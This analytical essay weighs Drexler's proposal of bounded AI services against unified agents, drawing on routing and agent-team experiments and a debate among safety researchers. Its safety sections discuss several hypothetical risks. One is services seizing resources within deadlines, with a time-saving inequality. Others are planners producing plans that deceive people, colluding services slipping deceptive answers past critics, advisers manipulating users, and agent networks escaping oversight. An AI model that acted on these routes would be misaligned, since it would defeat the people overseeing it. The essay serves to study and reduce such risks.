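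A simple rule can capture much of the benefit of using several models. In *Most of the LLM Routing Gap Is Task Type*, Lee (2026) gave 14 models the same 294 questions, covering seven types of task in Korean, English and Hindi. An answer counted only if the model got it right in two separate runs. The best single model answered 245 questions for $7.69 per run. A table that assigned kinds of question to models in advance answered 262 for $3.33. Choosing by task type recovered 21 of the 29 questions that the best model got wrong and some other model got right.

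This looks much like Drexler's picture of models that each suit a region of task space. But Lee chose and scored the assignments on the same questions, so they would probably do worse on new ones. The savings also came from differences in strength and price among general-purpose models, so they are little evidence of whether narrow systems could replace such models.

Drexler's proposed lookup does fairly well in this setting. Lee cites an earlier comparison of 21 routing methods, in which a method that simply looked up the nearest questions in an embedding space came first or second on all five benchmarks. But even the best methods fell 10 to 30 percentage points short of perfect routing.

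### Teams of agents

A router gives the whole question to one model, so it can't show whether several services could do a complex job together. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, tested this more directly by comparing single agents with four kinds of team. They ran 260 configurations on six benchmarks, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Single agents and teams had the same tools, instructions and overall computing budget, so a single agent could take more steps than each team member.

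For five of the benchmarks, the effects of using a team were:

| Work | Change in average success, relative to a single agent |
|---|---|
| Financial analysis | +57 to +81% |
| Web research | −35 to +9% |
| Office tasks | −11 to +6% |
| Fixing software | −15 to −2% |
| Planning in Minecraft | −70 to −39% |

On the sixth, command-line work, one kind of team gained 2 per cent and another lost 19 per cent.

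Financial analysis suited teams because their members could research different sources in parallel. With an orchestrator, the average score rose from 0.349 to 0.631. The Minecraft tasks had steps that depended on each other. To craft a stone wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, placed the materials and made the wall. A team assigned researching the recipe, checking the inventory and crafting to separate agents, even though the lookup was instant and every agent could already see the inventory.

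The results support Drexler's view for work that divides easily and Ngo's for work that doesn't. Kim and colleagues also found that extra agents tended to reduce performance once a single agent succeeded more than about 45 per cent of the time. Teams may therefore become less useful as models improve, although people will also give better models harder jobs. The 45 per cent figure is only a rough guide, since the statistical model behind it explained little more than a third of the variation in performance.

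Each team ran on one general model, so its members had different roles but the same underlying abilities. The experiment therefore measured the drawbacks of dividing work without the full benefit of specialists. The equal budgets also did not account for the time teams can save by working in parallel.

Larger teams need more coordination. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) reports that, in building web applications, token use per agent was lowest with about eight agents. Beyond that, coordination used more tokens than the additional agents saved.

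### A specialist in protein design

OpenAI is known for general models, but its *Accelerating life sciences research with Retro Biosciences* describes a specialised one, GPT-4b micro, trained on proteins along with information about their evolution and function. As with language models, larger versions trained on more data did predictably better on protein benchmarks. OpenAI cautions that such computer-based tests are often of limited value because it is unclear whether higher scores make a model more useful in practice.

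This gives Drexler some support, since a leading developer of general models still found a specialist worth building. But if specialists also improve with size, a good one may need a lot of data and computing power, and a general model would spread the cost of these over many tasks, as Barnett argued.

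## Whether a system of services would be safer

If services were clearly safer than a unified agent, developers would have a reason to prefer them even where they performed somewhat worse. Drexler argues that they would be safer, but his reasons are scattered across his report and rest on different assumptions, so some could be wrong even if others are right.

### Small goals

Bostrom lists five instrumental subgoals: staying in existence, keeping one's goals intact, becoming more intelligent, improving technology and acquiring resources. These are of little use to a translation service, whose task ends once the sentence is translated. In Section 19, Drexler extends this point to running the whole system. Consulting users, choosing services, supplying them with computing power and upgrading them are all tasks with a deadline and a budget.

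A deadline doesn't remove every reason to gather resources. Ngo once asked whether a service would seize extra resources if they helped with its bounded task. Shah answered that it would, and that the hope was that it couldn't seize and use them in time. Suppose a job takes w hours on the hardware at hand, and getting k times as much hardware takes s hours. The detour saves time if

s + w/k < w, which means s < w(1 − 1/k)

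With ten times the hardware, a ten-second translation leaves less than nine seconds for the detour, but a 30-day engineering job leaves almost 27 days. The protection is therefore strong for short tasks and weakens as tasks get longer.

A bounded service can also produce a plan with unbounded effects. In the comments under Shah's summary, Wei Dai imagined asking a planning service how to cure cancer. He saw no reason the time limit would prevent a plan that involved deceiving people who might interfere, or even human extinction. Shah conceded this, but said the dangerous subgoals would be in the plan instead of the planner. He thought this would make them easier for people to find and fix, though he couldn't say exactly why. Drexler would divide cancer research into many tasks and have physicians, reviewers and regulators oversee them. This answer is reasonable for a hospital or a drug company,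 but less so for someone who asks for the whole plan and sends it straight to another machine.

Drexler also accepts that the system as a whole will tend towards the goals on Bostrom's list. Useful software stays in use, competition improves chips and algorithms, and services earn money. He calls these tendencies tropisms, after the biological term for growth in response to a stimulus, such as a plant bending towards light. He notes that the world economy has the same tendencies, and nobody thinks it has a will. The comparison is only partly reassuring, because economies can do a lot of harm without a will.

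### Penalties for waste and side effects

People often assume that optimising an AI system more strongly makes it more dangerous. In Section 8, Drexler argues that the opposite can be true for bounded tasks. A racing car can't carry a busload of passengers, because its designers left out everything that would slow it down. Developers could similarly choose the AI system with the highest value of

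V − λR − μE

where V is the value of the result, R the resources used, E the harm from side effects, and λ and μ the weights the developers give to these costs. Stronger optimisation would then remove abilities and plans that don't help with the task. Developers could even set λ above the real price of computing to keep a system narrow. Components built this way would have "no spare time to daydream about world domination".

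The penalty on resources discourages unneeded abilities only if they use extra resources. Developers train a foundation model's broad abilities once and share them among many tasks, so removing an ability may take more resources than leaving it in. In 2023, Drexler observed that developers face pressure to make language models smaller and cheaper, but that demand also grows as models become more capable. People then run more copies, which use more resources in total and have more effect on the world.

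The penalty on side effects requires measuring them. Drexler suggests training models to predict what people would approve of, using large collections of human opinions. By 2023 he thought language models had made this possible. A system that consulted such a model could learn, for instance, that people would object to forced brain surgery as a way of making them happy.

Approval may be a poor measure of what is good for people, however. Scott Alexander's *Book Review* (2019), an essay on Drexler's report, describes a concern of Paul Christiano, then a researcher at OpenAI, that AI services would be better at meeting objective criteria, such as clicks or profits, than at giving people real value. Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019) attributes this difference to trial and error. A system can try many messages to get Bob to vote for Alice and keep the ones that work. Trial and error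 is much less help in working out whether Bob *should* vote for Alice, which requires understanding what he wants for society. Similarly, a police force might find it easier to reduce reported crime than actual crime.

Christiano expects people to correct such measures until the system becomes too complicated for them to understand. Companies might eventually profit mostly by manipulating customers and regulators, even though no machine had seized power. This could happen with unified agents too, but it is a particular problem for a system of services, which needs some standard of success for each of its many tasks. Models of approval would help with obvious abuses but would do less about the gap between reported satisfaction and a good life, which is one of Christiano's examples.

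### Limits on information and memory

Nobody fully understands what happens inside a large neural network, but Drexler argues in Section 9 that developers can still control what goes in and out. A component can't pass on information it doesn't have, however it encodes its messages. It can infer some things that nobody told it, but a system that knew physics and no language couldn't work out the contents of a Wikipedia article.

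Developers can also give a component access to an outside tool during training, so that it uses the tool instead of developing the same ability itself. Developers can then learn something about what the component is doing from its requests. If a system that organised food production started using services for making neurotoxins, this could trigger a warning.

These controls depend on developers deciding what information each component has, which was more plausible with the narrow systems of 2018. A food planner built on a foundation model might already have some knowledge of toxicology and not need to request it. Monitoring would still be useful when the planner tried to act, for example by ordering chemicals.

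Memory is another difficulty, because even a fixed network could write notes to an external memory during one task and read them during the next. Shah's objection about systems that learn or plan while in use therefore applies here. The network could pursue one plan across a series of short tasks, so the time limit on each task would no longer limit the plan.

Drexler replied in general terms in 2023 that persistent memory is optional for language models. That is true, but developers who leave it out for safety get a less useful assistant, because it can't remember last week's work.

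### Many agents, one goal?

Some AI safety researchers assumed that a group of rational agents would behave like one larger rational agent. In Section 6, Drexler calls the case for this assumption "extraordinarily weak". Each service may act as if it were maximising a utility function, but nothing guarantees that the group will.

Majority voting gives a standard example. Suppose three planning services rank options A, B and C as follows:

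| Service | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | C |
| 2 | B | C | A |
| 3 | C | A | B |

Suppose that in a group of three agents, two prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. A utility function u representing the majority's preferences would need u(A) > u(B) > u(C) > u(A), which is impossible. Drexler adds that users can consult one service and then its competitor, which they couldn't do if the two were a single agent.

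This proves that a group needn't act as one agent, but it still could. Drexler says that problematic agents could emerge unintentionally from combinations of services, as animals with minds evolved from simpler ancestors. Services might also collude. In Section 20, he lists conditions that would make collusion harder: many participants, different histories and aims, one-off decisions that others mostly can't observe, and a task in which a single defector can spoil the scheme. He would have some services propose answers and others look for faults, with no memory of earlier rounds.

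If each of n critics has an independent chance p of exposing a deceptive answer, the answer gets past all of them with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. For p = 0.3 and ten critics, this is about 3 per cent. But if the critics are identical copies that notice the same things, the probability is still 70 per cent. The method therefore depends on differences between the critics, which is a problem when many services run on the same few foundation models. Drexler suggested in 2023 that developers could diversify models through further training and different prompts. Experiments would be needed to show how independent this would make their mistakes.

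He also made a more damaging concession that year. His arguments about utility and instrumental subgoals show that rationality doesn't force an intelligent system to pursue large goals. But language models learn to imitate many kinds of people, and he wrote that they could readily play the worst sort of agent regardless of what rationality requires. A model with no goals of its own might still propose plans for world conquest if prompted to play that role. Drexler held that a system playing such a role in effect becomes that kind of agent. Developers therefore can't rule out this danger by showing that a service has no rational need for power.

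### Who makes the decisions

Drexler expects AI systems to take over decisions that must be made quickly, such as launching defensive missiles or trading shares. In Section 27, he argues that people can keep the strategic decisions without losing much. If a machine can make excellent decisions, it can also offer people excellent options to choose from. Strategies change slowly and can include fast responses decided in advance. For example, the United States has revised its nuclear strategy over decades, but the strategy provides for an overwhelming counterstrike at short notice.

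An adviser might still manipulate the people it advises. In Section 25, Drexler proposes judging advice by the expected result *if people follow it*. Suppose plan A is worth 10 and people would accept it half the time, while plan B is worth 8 and they would accept it 90 per cent of the time, and a refused plan is worth nothing. An adviser judged on overall results scores 0.5 × 10 = 5 for A and 0.9 × 8 = 7.2 for B, so it can raise its score by recommending B or by exaggerating the merits of A. An adviser judged on results if followed scores 10 for A and 8 for B, and gains nothing from persuasion. Drexler warns, however, that companies competing for customers may prefer advice that people like to hear.

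Competition may also push people out of the process altogether. In *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services*, Ngo considers a chief executive who can't improve on an AI system's strategy or on how another system carries it out. The company then has no reason to keep the executive. Its narrow systems might merge into one that makes decisions and acts on them, with an unbounded goal such as maximising shareholder value. According to Ngo, Drexler agreed that this was dangerous and considered it more relevant than other threats.

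Shah expected people to stay involved in nearly all important decisions for a long time. He compared this to following directions from Google Maps while checking that the road isn't closed. The machine would do most of the thinking, so checking its work wouldn't slow things down much. Ngo replied that the machine would then effectively be the chief executive, and the person would be more like a board of directors.

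Both descriptions could be accurate, because a quick check preserves a veto but only catches mistakes the person can recognise. Drexler's forecast also depends on leaders not trusting machines to choose as they would wish. If the machines do well for years, leaders will come to trust them, whether or not that trust is justified, and will have less reason to keep control.

### The orchestrator

Even if every service has a bounded task, something has to combine the services. Ngo argues that an orchestrator able to assign services to arbitrary new tasks would need a broad understanding of the world and superhuman planning. It would probably also need very long training episodes, because it would have to carry out and monitor complex plans. If it had goals of its own, it could use all the other services to pursue them, and the system would then act as a unified agent.

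Shah replied that a system can have broad understanding and still perform a bounded task, such as translation. He added that people could watch which services the orchestrator used and limit the information each one received. He agreed with the answer Ngo had expected from Drexler, that the orchestrator could consist of bounded services. For instance, one service might divide up the job while others chose providers and checked the results.

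For Ngo, this again depends on whether tasks divide well. A bounded orchestrator could compete if planning and supervision split neatly. Otherwise, a single system that plans far ahead would do better, and companies would have an incentive to use it. Kim and colleagues' comparison of agent teams with single agents suggests that the answer depends on the task, since teams did much better at financial analysis and much worse at planning in Minecraft. Safety and competitiveness are hard to separate because the orchestrator that is easiest to control may not work best.

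### Misuse, and which services come first

In Section 14, Drexler warns that AI services could help people build dangerous unified agents, give criminals and hostile governments new abilities, disrupt jobs and privacy, and supply addictive products that people welcome even as they suffer from them. Interacting services could also produce unintended agent-like behaviour. In 2023 he wrote that language models had made the risks more concrete and urgent. He expected the main threat to come from people acting irresponsibly, maliciously or in pursuit of power.

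Dai thought this emphasis on misuse was too narrow. In his comments on Shah's summary, he argued that AI could also worsen the ordinary weaknesses of well-meaning people, for instance by changing their circumstances faster than they could adapt. Shah was more hopeful, since services could look for people's blind spots or assess whether a plan would close off future options. But Dai worried that many other services would have to exist before these protective ones could, and that it would be hard to restrict access to them in the meantime. Shah agreed. A tool for solving a narrow technical problem may be enough to create a dangerous technology, while judging that technology's effects on society takes much broader reasoning.

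Dai's other objection concerns Drexler's plan for defending against unified agents. In Section 32, Drexler proposes "unopposed preparation", in which the world uses highly capable services to prepare before such agents arrive. Some services would devise attacks in simulations while others designed defences, with the defenders given far greater resources. Governments or other institutions could then set up security systems and monitor anyone with the physical means to do serious harm.

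Dai couldn't see what would guarantee enough time to prepare the defences. Services good enough to design them might also be good enough to help someone assemble an agent, and a person who hoped to take over the world would have a strong motive to assemble one before the defences were ready. Shah suspected that Drexler would expect such an agent not to be much more capable than the services around it. Dai answered that ordinary policing and military defence would then be enough, so Drexler wouldn't need a special plan for unified agents.

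Dai guessed that Drexler expected a delay because unified agents would require conceptual breakthroughs. Shah partly supported this, noting that existing methods trained systems to optimise over limited periods and that very long-term planning might be unusually hard. But he agreed that Drexler's arguments weren't strong enough that everyone should accept them. Peter McCluskey, another commenter, pointed out another assumption, that fairly responsible organisations would develop these services well before anyone else had equally powerful AI. He found this plausible but thought it was one of the weakest parts of the analysis. Drexler's later view that general agents may be easier to build than he had believed makes a long period of preparation even less likely.

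Ngo accepts that superintelligent services would be significantly less likely than unified agents to cause an existential catastrophe. But he expects unified agents to overtake services eventually, and tentatively concludes that technical safety research should focus on the agents. He reasons that a small proportional reduction in a large risk can matter more than a large proportional reduction in a small one. For example, cutting a 50 per cent risk by a tenth removes 5 percentage points, while cutting a 5 per cent risk by nine-tenths removes only 4.5.

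### General intelligence that nobody designed

Drexler mostly describes systems that developers put together deliberately. In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) consider how such systems might form without a plan. They cite Drexler's report as a precedent and propose that general intelligence may first appear as a "patchwork" of agents, none of them generally intelligent. In a small example, one agent collects market news, another extracts figures from company filings, a third analyses the trends, and an orchestrator turns the results into a report. With enough such agents and common standards for communication, the network might be able to do nearly everything people can.

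Tomašev and colleagues worry that nobody would notice if a network of agents became generally intelligent. Developers can test a single model before releasing it, but a network of agents from many companies is never released as a whole. Its abilities might grow gradually, or suddenly when somebody introduced a better orchestrator. The agents could collude or fail to coordinate, and so many would contribute to each outcome that it would be difficult to hold anyone responsible. They might even hire people for narrow jobs while setting the objectives themselves, which would reverse the division of labour that Drexler recommends.

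They suggest watching for groups of agents that regularly solve problems no member can solve alone, and for stable clusters that exchange a lot of information. *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (2026), a proposal for governing economies of AI agents, likewise concludes that evaluating agents one at a time isn't enough, and that monitoring should look for general intelligence in both single agents and networks. These arguments concern what could happen, and neither work shows that such a patchwork already exists.

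Tomašev and colleagues would combine rules for markets between agents, safety measures for each agent, monitoring and regulation. They acknowledge that several layers provide robust protection only if their failures are largely uncorrelated, the same condition Drexler's critics have to meet. Some of the market rules would keep agents away from the open internet, real financial systems and critical infrastructure, and have people check outputs before they affect the outside world. These restrictions would make the agents safer but less useful, so companies would again have a reason to loosen them.
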